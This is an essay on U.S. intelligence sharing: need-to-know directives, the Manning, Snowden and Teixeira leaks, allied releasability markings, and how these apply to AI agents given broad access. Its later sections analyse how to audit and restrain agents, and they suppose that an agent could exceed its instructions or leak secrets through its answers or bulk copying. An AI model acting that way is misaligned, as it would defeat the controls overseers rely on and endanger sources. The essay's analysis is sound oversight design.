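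Government officials told the Congressional Research Service or said publicly that wider sharing had helped prevent several serious attacks and contributed to the operation against Osama bin Laden in May 2011. These officials were defending their own policies, and by then the WikiLeaks disclosures had shown one of the drawbacks of wider sharing.

Four months before the attack, an NCTC official argued in *Information Sharing, Dot Connecting and Intelligence Failures* (Travers, 2009) that a searchable catalog could not solve the problem of connecting information. He wrote that seeing a document's title and then requesting the document would do nothing for the large-scale data processing that might uncover links between terrorists. A computer has to compare the contents of a visa application, a money transfer and an intercepted call to find that they involve the same man. Nobody would know to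 request all three without already suspecting the connection. No office in the government had access to all the relevant foreign and domestic data, and Travers proposed a central effort, probably under the DNI, with nearly unlimited access. Lawyers and civil libertarians would sit beside the people processing the data.

Travers was right about the catalog but too confident about the watchlist. He thought a central database of suspected terrorists had largely fixed the failures in the Mihdhar and Hazmi case. Abdulmutallab's name was in that database when he boarded his flight, but it was not on the list that would have stopped him from boarding.

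The White House's finding supports an argument now made for using AI in intelligence, that the bottleneck is synthesis. An AI agent could have compared the father's warning with every report on Yemen, tried other spellings of the name, and repeated the search whenever a new report arrived.

But many of the pieces are false. Travers lists lies, bad memories, hearsay and malicious tips, and he had often seen the wrong pieces connected and the wrong warnings issued. In a hypothetical case, an agent that compares a million pairs of records a day and wrongly links one pair in ten thousand would produce a hundred false leads a day, and someone would have to check each one. The bottleneck would then move from the people who read reports to the people who check leads. Any review that starts from a known attacker makes the right connection look easier to find than it was.

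The plot is also a better argument for letting AI read what an office may already read than for giving it broader access. If the analysts could already see everything relevant, an agent limited to their permissions could have made the connection. The case for broader access rests on the reports the CIA had not distributed and on Travers's point that no office could see all the data.

### Can an agent have a need to know?

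The directive appears to be still in force. ODNI's official list, *Policies*, still showed it in July 2026, under a notice that intelligence policies were being reviewed for compliance with "Executive direction". The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* notes amendments to many other directives but none to this one. ODNI issued a separate directive on artificial intelligence in January 2025.

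An AI agent does not fit the 2009 definition of authorized personnel. It might count as "acting on behalf of" an intelligence agency, but it is not a U.S. person. ODNI's *IC Enterprise Attribute Exchange Between IC Attribute Services Unified Identity Attribute Set* (2012) applies the definition in the same way. This specification lists the labels, or attributes, that agencies' computers exchange to control access to files. It covers both people and "non-person entities", such as servers and applications.

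| Attribute | Person | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized IC person | Yes or no | Not applicable |
| Authority to operate | Not applicable | Yes or no |
| Clearance | Highest clearance held | Highest classification it can handle |
| Compartments | Those the person may access | Those it may access or process |
| Topic and region | The person's need to know | The software's need to know |
| Country | Citizenship | Citizenship of whoever administers or controls it |

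Software can therefore have its own need to know, defined by topic and region, but it cannot have the status that triggers the presumption in Directive 501. Defining need to know this way works for a translation program that an agency uses only on reports about one region, but it works less well for an agent investigating a freighter, because the investigation may lead into any topic. ODNI has since published a version of the specification dated November 2021, so the details may have changed.

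Alternatively, the agent can act on its user's authority. It searches with the analyst's permissions, and any request it sends to a steward counts as hers. This fits the directive reasonably well if she has given the agent one task, knows what it is looking for, and answers for how it uses what it finds. It fits less well if the agent works overnight on a standing instruction or serves a whole office. No single person's assignment then explains why the agent opened a particular file, and a steward would be presuming a need to know that nobody had considered.

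Directive 501 allows ODNI to limit how many people can retrieve information if the agencies cannot adequately audit them. ODNI's *Fine Access Control* extends auditing to non-person entities. No human auditor could read the full log of an agent that opens thousands of files a day. If officials applied the same limit to software, they would have to restrict agents' access until they could reliably check those logs automatically.

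### "Everything it needs"

On August 10, 2026, the intelligence community's chief information officer, Douglas Cossa, told a Defense Intelligence Agency conference in Tampa that AI agents had upended the agencies' "zero trust" approach to security. Zero trust requires users and devices to keep proving who they are and what they may do, even inside a secure network. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) quotes him describing a move from "least privileged access or no access" to giving an agent "everything it needs to be operating independently".

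The two are literally compatible, since least privilege also gives a program everything its job needs. But an agent that works "independently" chooses its own next step, so nobody can list in advance what it will need, and in practice "everything it needs" tends to mean everything it might need.

Cossa's solution was a common identity system. Each agent would receive something like a digital birth certificate, and agencies would attach "fine-grain" entitlements to it, meaning narrow permissions that let particular data reach the functions that require it. He said the government had no such system across agencies, but his office had paid for work on one and planned to begin testing tools that autumn.

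The idea is older than AI agents. In 2009, Directive 501 called for an attribute-based identity system that would automatically authorize and audit users across the intelligence community. Until that system was in place, agency heads were to keep lists of names. ODNI's *Attribute-Based Authorization and Access Management* (2010) then required agencies to use attributes to control access for "personnel or processes", so it covered software from the start. Cossa was still asking for a common system sixteen years later, which suggests that the hard part is getting the agencies to agree on one.

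A common identity system would let a steward see which agent had made a request, which office ran it and on whose behalf it was acting. Investigators could trace a leak to one agent, and an administrator could cut off that agent's access to every agency's files at once. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in the Breaking Defense article that need-to-know limits on the data itself can contain the damage from one person's mistake. Those limits would also contain the damage from an agent's mistakes.

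But an identity system only enforces the permissions that officials have chosen. In the freighter case, someone would have had to decide beforehand that an agent tracking ships could open a Treasury banking inquiry. Directive 501 gives that decision to the Treasury steward, whose informant would suffer if the decision were wrong.

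## Manning, Snowden and Teixeira: leaks from shared networks

When the 9/11 Commission argued for wider sharing, it had no disaster caused by sharing to weigh against the one caused by withholding information. Three later leaks may count as such disasters. Between 2010 and 2023, Manning, Snowden and Teixeira, who all held valid clearances, each took a large collection of secrets from a classified network where they had access to far more than their jobs required.

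### Manning and the State Department's cables

Chelsea Manning, an Army private then known as Bradley, was an intelligence analyst supporting military operations in Iraq. In 2010 she gave WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, about 260,000 State Department cables (messages between diplomats and Washington) and 90,000 intelligence reports. Many of the cables concerned countries unrelated to her work. Senator Susan Collins gave these figures at a March 2011 hearing, published as the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012).

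The cables were on a military network because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had asked for them. Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's under secretary for management, testified that they had paid State to load selected cables onto a database that SIPRNet users could search. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) dates this database, called Net-Centric Diplomacy, to 2006. According to the Congressional Research Service, SIPRNet had between 400,000 and 500,000 Pentagon users. Some sites on the network required a password, but Manning needed no special privilege to get the material she took.

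Nobody had made sure that those users needed the cables. Kennedy said it would be a "grave mistake" for State to decide which lieutenant in another department should see which cable, so State left that to the department receiving them. Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, said that the owner of each SIPRNet site decided who could use it. Each department could therefore think of need to know as someone else's job. State did sort cables by role for its own staff, sending one set to the French desk and another to the Japan desk, so a diplomat in Washington may have had access to fewer cables than an Army private in Iraq.

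The Pentagon had also chosen speed over control. "We took a risk," Ferguson told the senators. Many agencies in the United States had blocked their computers from copying files to removable media for a decade or more, but units in the war zone could copy freely to pass information quickly to allies and between networks. Congress had required audit tools on classified systems in 2007, but by the time of the leak the Pentagon's monitoring software ran on about 40 percent of its systems in the continental United States. The software was not available in the war zone, where Ferguson said the systems were too "cobbled together" to support it easily. Collins pointed out that her credit card company could spot an odd charge almost at once, while the military had missed a quarter of a million downloads in less than two months.

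Collins also cited press reports that Manning had assaulted colleagues and had mental health problems, and that supervisors had advised against sending her to the front. Ferguson would not discuss an open investigation, but he conceded that the Pentagon had not trained supervisors well enough to recognize such warning signs, and that some feared that reporting the signs would reflect badly on them.

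The size of the network matters as much as any one user. Suppose that each of *n* users has a chance *q* of leaking in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *q* is one in a million, an invented figure, and *n* is 450,000, the chance of a leak is about 36 percent a year. Background checks can lower *q*, but would have to make it extremely small to protect a network of this size. Limiting each user to one percent of the files would not change the chance of a leak, but it would cut the damage from each one by a factor of about a hundred.

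### What the Pentagon and State changed

The Pentagon removed the ability to write to removable media from about 88 percent of SIPRNet machines. The rest kept it under strict controls, such as designated kiosks where two people had to be present. Ferguson, who was defending a policy only months old, said units could still move information as fast as before. If he was right, letting everyone copy files had brought almost no benefit, and the permission would have failed even a generous version of the test for granting access.

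The Pentagon also planned to give every SIPRNet user an identity card by the end of 2012. Teresa Takai, its chief information officer, said that linking each person's role to particular information would take longer. Collins favored role-based access, with a supervisor's approval for anything outside a person's role, but she worried that narrowly defined roles would bring back the old barriers between agencies.

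State removed its database from SIPRNet in November 2010. It could do this alone, although the Pentagon had asked for the database and paid for it. State had also suffered much of the harm from the leak. Kennedy said some foreign governments had become less willing to share information. Senator Joseph Lieberman, the committee's chairman, said foreign leaders had told him, only half joking, that they hoped their conversations would not appear on WikiLeaks.

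The State Department kept sending cables through JWICS, the top secret network, and through an older system that serves more than 65 agencies. It explained in written testimony that the older system distributes cables according to profiles of what each agency needs. Kennedy said that State had posted about 250,000 cables to the SIPRNet database, roughly the number that Manning took, and had distributed 2.4 million by other routes in the same period. He insisted that State was holding nothing back. Either the database had added little, or its users lost more when it was withdrawn than he acknowledged. A profile delivers only cables on subjects that an agency has already named, so it would not help with an open-ended search like the freighter investigation.

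### Executive Order 13587

At the time of the hearing, the White House was reviewing how to protect classified networks. In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which covered both sharing and safeguarding classified information on computer networks. It left agency heads responsible for their own networks, but each had to name a senior official to oversee both sharing and safeguarding, assess the agency's compliance, and set up a program to detect and prevent insider threats. An insider threat is the danger that someone with authorized access will use it to do harm.

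The order also created a steering committee of senior officials and an interagency task force on insider threats, led by the Attorney General and the DNI. It made the Secretary of Defense and the director of NSA jointly responsible for developing technical safeguards. In November 2012 the White House issued minimum standards that required agencies to monitor what users do on classified networks, train their employees, and bring relevant information together for analysis.

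That last requirement is the core of an insider-threat program. A burst of downloads or a quarrel with a manager may have an innocent explanation, but an analyst who sees both in the same week has more reason to ask questions. The Air Force's version, which it calls a hub, combines network monitoring and audit records with personnel, police, medical and legal information.

Much of this was unfinished when the next leak began. Congress had given the intelligence agencies until October 2013 to set up automated detection. Edward Snowden started his mass downloads in July 2012 at the NSA, whose director shared responsibility for the new safeguards.

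### Snowden and the privileges of an administrator

Snowden worked for the contractor Dell as a systems administrator at NSA's center in Hawaii, where part of his job was to move large numbers of files between internal servers. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) reports that he removed more than 1.5 million documents. Some came from colleagues' personal network drives, which he searched using administrator privileges broader than the task required. He also obtained colleagues' credentials, and one of those colleagues lost a security clearance and resigned.

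Administrators are a separate problem from readers with too many permissions, and better permissions for analysts don't solve it. Need to know restricts readers by subject, but administrators maintain the system, so they handle files on every subject. They may also set other people's permissions. Their work rarely requires them to read a document, but on an ordinary system anyone who can move or repair a file can usually open it. The remedies are to encrypt files so that administrators can handle but not read them, require a second person for sensitive operations, and have fewer administrators.

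Several people and offices had partial warnings. When Snowden worked at the CIA, his supervisor recorded six counseling sessions about his behavior in about seven months. In 2010 the CIA refused him access to its information because of an entry in a clearance database that the agencies share. NSA had missed the entry because it had checked the database three weeks too early. Investigators who rechecked his background in 2011 never contacted his CIA supervisors, and the only character references they consulted were his mother and his girlfriend. In June 2012, a few weeks before the downloads began, he was reprimanded after a dispute with an NSA manager.

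A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's drive held far more data than most employees' and asked him why. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties, and the matter ended there. An unusual volume of files is a useful warning sign only in jobs that do not normally involve moving files in bulk.

The committee was critical of Snowden and did not interview him or his co-workers, relying partly on officials who had read reports of interviews with those co-workers. It concluded that most of the documents concerned military and intelligence programs that did not affect privacy, and estimated that the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars to limit the damage. Snowden says that he never shared the full collection with anyone. His disclosures also benefited the public by leading Congress in 2015 to end NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records.

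NSA responded with a two-person rule for administrators. In August 2013 its director, General Keith Alexander, said that the agency would cut its systems administrators by about 90 percent and automate much of their work. Having fewer administrators reduces the number of people who might leak, but the software that replaces them has the same privileges, and somebody must still control it. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee reported that the Pentagon's inspector general had found that NSA had yet to carry out its security improvements effectively. The committee said in its summary that it remained worried about another mass disclosure.

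### Teixeira and the supervisors who knew

Ten years after Snowden, another junior computer specialist took secrets from a network he was supposed to maintain. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, worked at an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. His maintenance access to JWICS also let him read the intelligence on it. On some night shifts, his three-person crew was alone in the building, and its main duties were to monitor the heating and cooling system and answer the phones. According to Defense One (2023), hundreds of classified documents leaked. Teixeira posted them on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers.

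The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four occasions on which colleagues saw that something was wrong.

| Date | What colleagues saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | Teixeira viewing intelligence on top secret sites | They told his supervisor, who made no written record |
| September 15, 2022 | Teixeira copying information onto a note | They told him to shred it and stop his research, but nobody checked that he had shredded it |
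| October 25, 2022 | Teixeira citing apparently secret details in a briefing | They ordered him to stop his "deep dives" |
| January 30, 2023 | Teixeira viewing intelligence again | Security officials received a much milder account |

The unit wrote memoranda about the last three incidents but did not give them to security officials. The Inspector General found that three people had deliberately failed to report what they knew. Some in the unit had feared that security officials might "overreact". The Air Force's insider-threat hub existed to combine such reports, but nobody sent it these.

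Many in the unit thought that a clearance and a JWICS account entitled them to read whatever they could find. The Inspector General blamed inconsistent rules for part of this confusion. Most of the rules make the person who grants access to a secret responsible for need to know, and only some also forbid people to acquire information that their duties do not require. Relying on the person who grants access works when one officer hands another a folder, but on a network an administrator opens an account once, and the user then chooses thousands of documents without anyone handing them over.

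The unit had made matters worse by inviting its computer specialists to weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The Inspector General called the practice improper. The reformers of 2004 had not asked for this kind of sharing, and the briefings made it harder for colleagues to tell Teixeira that he had no need to know what was on the network.

MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reports that the Guard punished people ranging from sergeants to colonels and removed the commander of the intelligence wing. The Air Force also took the wing's intelligence group off its mission, gave the work to other units, and said it had improved its procedures for need to know and classified access. Supervisors and their unit were thus penalized for failing to enforce the rules, but only after the leak had become public.

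### Did sharing cause the leaks?

The Congressional Research Service quotes Mike Rogers, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, as saying in 2011, "Need-to-share got us into trouble with WikiLeaks." Supporters of sharing blamed weak enforcement. Lieberman said that critics wanted to use an axe where the problem needed a scalpel, and the Markle Task Force, whose ideas had shaped the 2004 act, told the Senate that WikiLeaks was not a reason to share less information about terrorism.

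One way to test these claims is to ask which safeguard would have prevented each leak, though the answers are judgments because nobody can rerun the events.

| Leak | Keeping files within the agency that produced them | Limiting readers to what their jobs required | Raising an alarm at unusual volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | Would have protected the cables, but not the Pentagon's own reports | Would have prevented most of it | Would probably have cut it short |
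| Snowden | Would have made little difference | Would have helped only if it bound administrators | Doubtful, because his job involved bulk transfers |
| Teixeira | Would have left less for him to find | Would have prevented most of it | Doubtful, because he took hundreds of files over many months |

The diplomatic cables were the only large part of these losses that depended on sharing between agencies. Snowden took most of his documents from the agency where he worked, and NSA would have needed administrators even without the 9/11 Commission. Rogers's claim is therefore too broad. But the table only partly supports those who blame weak enforcement instead, because "enforcement" can mean either monitoring how people use broad access or limiting access to what each person's job requires. Limiting access seems the better safeguard in all three cases, but it also means less sharing, since it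 would involve preventing someone like Manning from opening cables about distant countries.

The security side objects to monitoring mainly because it catches a leak after the loss. The dates in the Teixeira case support this objection. The FBI believes that he began posting secrets in February 2022, and his colleagues first noticed his reading that July or August, so even a prompt report would have come about five months after the leak began. The Inspector General estimated that reporting would have shortened the leak by several months. That would have been useful, but it would not have recovered what he had already posted.

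Even late detection can keep much of the material secret when a leak is large and fast. Manning downloaded an average of more than 4,000 cables a day. If an alarm had stopped the downloads after the first day, more than 98 percent of the cables would have stayed secret. The Pentagon had not installed monitoring in Manning's case, where it would have been more valuable than in Snowden's or Teixeira's.

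Corin Stone, the official in charge of information sharing for the intelligence agencies, told the senators that there had been "bad apples" before and would be again. She meant this as a reason to manage the risk of sharing information rather than share less. The certainty of more bad apples is also the best argument for limiting how much any one person can reach, since screening and monitoring cannot bring *q* to zero.

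It is harder to say how useful the lost access had been. Lieberman's examples of successful sharing were cooperation between special forces and intelligence officers in war zones, and a chemical company that warned the FBI about a suspicious buyer. Neither involved putting diplomatic cables on SIPRNet. They are evidence that sharing can save lives, but not that half a million people needed this database.

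### What carries over to an AI agent

An AI agent with a permanent account would have the same standing access as Manning and Teixeira, who could open files whether or not a task called for them. An agent that maintains a network would also have this access, and it would be more worrying because it would hold administrator privileges like Snowden's. Administrators' tasks are often narrow enough that software could do them without permission to read the contents of files, and an agency that automates those tasks should remove that permission.

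The problem of volume also applies to AI agents, and it makes monitoring harder. If an agent routinely opens thousands of files a day, the number alone won't alert an auditor when the agent misuses its access. The auditor would need to check whether the files fit the agent's task, which Snowden's colleague could not easily do.

At ten files a second, a hypothetical agent could copy 250,000 cables in about seven hours, so an alarm at the end of the first day would come too late to protect any of them. A control on an agent therefore has to stop the transfer before it happens. One way to do this, based on the Pentagon's kiosks, is to let the agent read files but require a person to approve any large transfer out of the network. This would not stop the agent from including a secret in an ordinary answer to someone who should not see it.

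Grievance does not apply to AI agents the same way it does to people. An agent can exceed its instructions without resenting anyone, and it has no quarrels with managers or medical history for an insider-threat analyst to examine. Of the Air Force hub's sources, mainly the technical ones would help an analyst assess an agent. But the people who use agents can still have grievances. If a disgruntled analyst's agent is allowed to read more than she is, she gains access that nobody approved for her.

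Criminal punishment deters at least some people. A military court sentenced Manning to 35 years in prison, and she served about seven before Obama commuted the sentence. A federal judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years. Pentagon officials argued that merely knowing about the monitoring of SIPRNet "creates deterrence of willful mischief" (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). An AI agent has no liberty or career to lose, so monitoring it is useful only if someone intervenes as a result, though prosecution may still deter its users and builders.

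Supervisors should find it easier to intervene with an AI agent than with Teixeira, because suspending an agent does not ruin a young airman's career or betray a colleague. They may still hesitate if their office can no longer do its work without the agent.

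## Sharing with allies: the Afghan Mission Network and NATO's AI tools

An American officer in a coalition headquarters cannot show a secret American report to a British colleague, even one with a clearance and a need to know, unless an authorized official has approved its disclosure to Britain. Releasability rules determine which foreign governments may receive a piece of information, separately from whether an individual needs to know it. An AI agent that reads widely can be subject to these rules even when it has permission to open every file it uses.

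### Who may release a secret

The government calls this process foreign disclosure. Strictly, disclosure means showing or telling a secret to an authorized foreign recipient, and release means giving the recipient a copy to keep. Intelligence Community Directive 403, *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, sets the rules for intelligence. ODNI issued it in March 2013 but did not make it public until October 2015, according to *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (Aftergood, 2015).

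The head of each intelligence agency can approve a release, and so can a senior official the head appoints and the foreign disclosure officers that official authorizes. Foreign disclosure officers consider requests to share the agency's intelligence abroad. An officer who refuses a request must explain why in writing and help the requester look for an alternative, such as different wording. Agencies should generally answer routine requests within seven working days, and the DNI settles disputes that the agencies cannot resolve themselves.

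Under Directive 501, a steward needs specific facts to refuse an American analyst. The burden of proof is reversed for allies, so a disclosure officer must have a reason to approve a release. Normally, the release must bring the United States an identifiable benefit, and the recipient must be likely to protect the information. In exceptional cases, an official may accept weak protection if the expected benefit outweighs the likely damage. This is close to the earlier test, *p* × *B* > *q* × *L*, except that *B* counts an ally's gain only to the extent that it also helps the United States.

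ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* also requires the United States to get a country's consent before passing its intelligence to another country, and no American official can waive this requirement alone. For example, the United States may not give Britain a report it received from France unless France consents.

The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) sets separate rules for military secrets. A December 2025 security checklist, STIG Viewer's *Foreign National (FN) Systems Access* (2025), still cites the directive. The part of the Pentagon that produced the information normally decides whether to disclose it. In actual or imminent hostilities, however, the head of a major command may disclose material up to top secret to an allied force that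 is taking part, and report it afterward. This gives the first decision to the person whose operation will suffer if an ally lacks information, though a Pentagon committee can then limit further disclosures.

The 1992 directive also tells officials to remove, where practical, references to documents that an ally cannot have, to avoid creating false expectations or prompting many requests. Directive 501 has the opposite rule for American analysts, who are supposed to learn that a record exists even if they cannot read it. Listing sources helps readers check an AI agent's work, but the agent would have to leave some of them out for an allied reader.

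### NOFORN and REL TO

Officials record their decisions in markings on the document and on each paragraph. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* defines four of them.

| Marking | What it means |
|---|---|
| NOFORN | No foreign recipient may have the information without the originating agency's consent |
| REL TO, with a list | The listed countries may have it, and any other country needs the originating agency's consent |
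| RELIDO | The originating agency leaves the decision to a senior disclosure official |
| DISPLAY ONLY, with a list | The listed countries may see it but not keep a copy |

Agencies must treat intelligence created since June 28, 2010 that carries no such marking as if it were RELIDO. If a writer reuses classified material from an unmarked report that predates that date, the new report must be NOFORN unless other guidance applies. An agent that searches a large archive will therefore pick up American-only restrictions that nobody chose for those documents.

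### Moving the war off SIPRNet

During the war in Afghanistan, American forces kept most of their information on SIPRNet, a network that their allies could not use. The NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) grew from about 5,000 troops around Kabul to well over 100,000 from 48 countries by 2010. *Lessons Learned from the Afghan Mission Network* (2014), a history written for the US Army by the research organization RAND, found that the force had been using four main networks: SIPRNet, an American-run network for counterterrorism partners, and two NATO networks.

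American units had the same habit in Iraq, but it mattered less there. Westphal and Lang (2014), in *Conducting Operations in a Mission Partner Environment*, note that partners supplied only 6 percent of the troops in Iraq at the peak of the 2007 surge, and that Americans commanded every sector except the one around Basra. Liaison officers and people carrying data between networks by hand could barely manage, and the process was slow and caused errors. During the 2010 surge in Afghanistan, partners supplied 27 percent of the troops, and many sector commanders were not American. Those commanders could not effectively use American surveillance and fire support that was available only on SIPRNet.

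Commanders also wanted to mix American and allied troops in units as small as a company. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, traced the older arrangement to two American rules that were hard to keep in mixed units: only US commanders could command US forces, and US forces fought only on SIPRNet.

Participants at a 2008 conference in Qatar rejected the idea of connecting the networks through guards, which are automated filters that check what passes between them. Guards work when data come in a fixed format, but soldiers also share plans, briefings and Word files. The participants warned that filtering such material would "break your sharing" without reducing the risk much. They proposed instead moving Americans in Afghanistan onto a network that the whole coalition could use.

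General David McKiernan, who commanded ISAF, endorsed the idea in January 2009. His successor, General Stanley McChrystal, required every partner nation to share data on the new Afghan Mission Network. *New Afghan Network Supports Coalition Sharing* (Miles, 2011) reports that McChrystal ordered the move of essential American data in January 2010 and that engineers equipped the first brigade within four weeks. RAND and Miles date the network's initial capability to 2010, while AFCEA gives October 23, 2009.

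Each country kept its own equipment and connected it to a NATO core at a single classification level. Westphal and Lang describe the principle that everything on such a network should be releasable to all members, which removes the need for filters between members. Officials therefore decide whether a report can be released before they post it, so a soldier who needs it at night does not have to find a disclosure officer. ISAF organized the data around eight shared tasks, including medical evacuation and defense against roadside bombs. RAND considered this a useful halfway point between need to know and need to share, since the task determined who saw what.

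At first people mostly used the network for calendars, meeting notices and chat. Then the United States began posting operational information, including surveillance, and its partners did the same. "People began sharing things they had never shared before," Richard Wittstruck, an Army engineer who helped set up the network, told Miles. By 2011 the network had 48 member nations.

RAND concluded that ISAF's members understood the battlefield better as a result. That is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from people who built or ran the network, Wittstruck among them, and RAND gives no figures for lives saved or operations improved. It acknowledges that members had to relax security restrictions but does not estimate how many leaks resulted. The strongest evidence is that the network fixed a serious defect by letting a commander share information with all of the troops assigned to him.

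The commanders who needed the information were able to force the change because they controlled the new network. A national authority runs SIPRNet for many users and missions, so no single commander can reshape it for one war. The change also burdened others. American units needed another set of equipment because they kept SIPRNet for material that allies could not have, and agencies whose intelligence went onto the coalition network had to trust dozens of governments to protect it.

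The shared network probably also improved security, because sharing a network removes one reason for letting units copy files to removable media, as Manning's unit could.

The Pentagon wanted such a network ready for the next war. Rear Admiral David Simpson of DISA said in Federal News Network's *DoD learns important lesson in developing coalition network* that the Pentagon did not want to "wait eight years to get the right network approach" again.

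### NATO's Maven system

NATO's newest shared system, the Maven Smart System, includes AI. Made by the American company Palantir, it grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 and combines data from many sources for military planning and operations. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by NATO's communications agency (NCIA), reports that the agency finalized the purchase of a NATO version on March 25, 2025. The system is for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. NATO acquired it six months after stating the requirement, and the planned applications include large language models, according to DefenseScoop. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted that American commands around the world already used Maven heavily.

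By August 2025 NATO had deployed the software across Allied Command Operations, and the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO's largest exercises, was training staff to use it. In March 2026 a NATO admiral told Janes (2026) that the alliance was introducing it in all its operational headquarters.

Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, said in a 2026 speech that NATO now has its most advanced platform for managing "identity-based access controls and permissions and need-to-know" (AFCEA, *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, 2026). His team had connected 15 systems to Maven in less than a year. It had also taken under six months to complete its work toward an authority to operate on NATO's secure network, and full accreditation was weeks away.

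Identity-based control can solve part of the releasability problem. If a Dutch officer asks a question, the software can limit its search to records the Netherlands may see, so the answer is safe to show her. The answer still needs its own marking, because she might forward it to a Canadian colleague. If it drew on an American report that Canada cannot have, the colleague would learn what was in the report.

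AFCEA's account of the speech does not explain how Maven marks an answer drawn from several nations' records, who approves that answer for release, or how American intelligence enters the NATO system. An outsider would need to know all three to judge whether the software follows the disclosure rules or leaves that to its users. NATO may have settled these points in unpublished documents. The American directives described above were written for human officials, and the newest is more than a decade old.

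NATO has another chance to test this. NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards* announced that Anduril, Palantir and Athea will each try out a platform for exchanging operational data among NATO's commands and member countries. The evaluators could measure how often an answer built from several countries' data can be shared with all of those countries.

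Some allies also worry that Maven would make them dependent on an American supplier. AFCEA reports that the Dutch House of Representatives called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, and that France has tested its own command system. A French general asked whether his army should "adopt Maven blindly". A country that distrusts the platform may put less of its own data on it, regardless of its access controls.

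### One answer from twenty sources

When a document contains paragraphs with different release markings, the whole document takes the most protective one. Under ODNI's 2016 manual on markings, a single NOFORN paragraph makes the whole document NOFORN, and so do two paragraphs whose release lists have no foreign country in common. Where the lists overlap, the overall marking can name only the countries on both lists, because the *NOFORN pamphlet*, a short guide to the markings, requires that every country named there be allowed to see everything in the document.

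| First source | Second source | Who may have the combined text |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK, Australia | US, UK, Canada | US and UK |
| US, Australia | US, Canada | US only |
| NOFORN | US, UK, Canada | US only |

A human author can often keep the rest of a report shareable by putting the American-only fact in its own paragraph, which a disclosure officer can then cut. This is harder with an agent's answer, because its value comes from combining facts. In the freighter case, an agent might conclude that the ship's owner will unload a weapons shipment on Thursday. The owner's name might come from a banking inquiry, the cargo from a photograph and the day from an intercepted call. If the call is NOFORN, an officer can remove "on Thursday", but an ally needs to know the day to stop the ship.

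The rules apply to the information in a text, not to everything its author read. An analyst who reads fifty reports and uses three can mark her paper according to those three. But an agent's answer may draw on anything it has read, and it is hard to prove that a particular report had no influence. A cautious agency will count every report the agent opened, so the number of sources can be very large.

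Suppose each source independently has a 90 percent chance of being releasable to a given partner. An answer drawn from *n* sources then has a 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> chance of being releasable.

| Sources used | Chance that the partner may have the answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

The 90 percent figure is invented, and real sources are not independent. Reports on one subject often come from the same agency and carry the same marking. If all twenty sources always shared a marking, the chance would stay at 90 percent, so the real chance is probably between 12 and 90 percent. The chance is lower when an answer must go to more than one partner. If each source had a 90 percent chance of being releasable to Britain and a separate 90 percent chance of being releasable to Canada, an answer from twenty sources would be releasable to both less than 2 percent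 of the time.

An agent that reads broadly can therefore reduce sharing. Suppose that an answer drawn from five sources would be worth 60 to a British commander, and a better one drawn from twenty would be worth 100. After accounting for the chance that he is allowed to see it, the first is worth about 35 to him and the second about 12. An American analyst gets the full 100 from the better answer whether or not it can be shared. An agency that tests its agent only on American users will therefore see that the answers have improved, but not that allies are getting less from them.

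### Separate agents and sanitized extracts

One remedy is to give each partner an agent that searches only what that partner may read. It would find eighteen of the twenty sources on average, and no marking would bar the partner from seeing its answer, although releasable facts can still reveal a secret when combined. The agents could all use the same model with different libraries. The Afghan Mission Network applied this idea to people by limiting everyone who worked on it to material the coalition could have.

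Setting up an agent for every possible audience would be impractical, because the United States has 31 NATO allies, which could form more than two billion different groups. Officials would have to choose a few standard groups and withhold from each group's agent anything that even one member is not allowed to see, so agents for larger groups could read less.

The more serious problem is that the withheld sources may be the most important. If the partner's agent can read eighteen reports that describe a weapons factory, and one of the two withheld reports says that the main informant is a liar, the agent will give a confident wrong answer. American analysts had a similar gap when early doubts about Curveball did not circulate. An American officer who has seen the full answer may know that her British colleague's version is wrong but have no authority to tell him.

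The other remedy is to let the agent read everything and then prepare a sanitized extract, a version without the details that an ally cannot have. ODNI's disclosure directive encourages such extracts by directing agencies to separate what they can release from what they cannot, for example with a tearline, which divides a report's restricted text from a version for wider distribution.

Preparing extracts takes staff time. If two of twenty sources are NOFORN, the officer may need consent from two agencies, each of which has seven working days to answer. In a hypothetical office where an agent writes 100 answers a day from twenty sources each, about 88 would need an extract. At fifteen minutes each, that is 22 hours of work a day, or nearly three full-time officers, not counting the wait for replies from other agencies.

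An agent could draft the extracts, and would handle ordinary prose much better than the filters that failed in Afghanistan. Software that proposes markings could also save time. But Directive 403 allows only government officials to make disclosure decisions, so an official would still have to approve each extract or set rules in advance for releasing a whole category. The requirement is sensible because a secret can't be taken back once an ally has read it, and a model that removes an informant's name may leave in a detail that identifies him.

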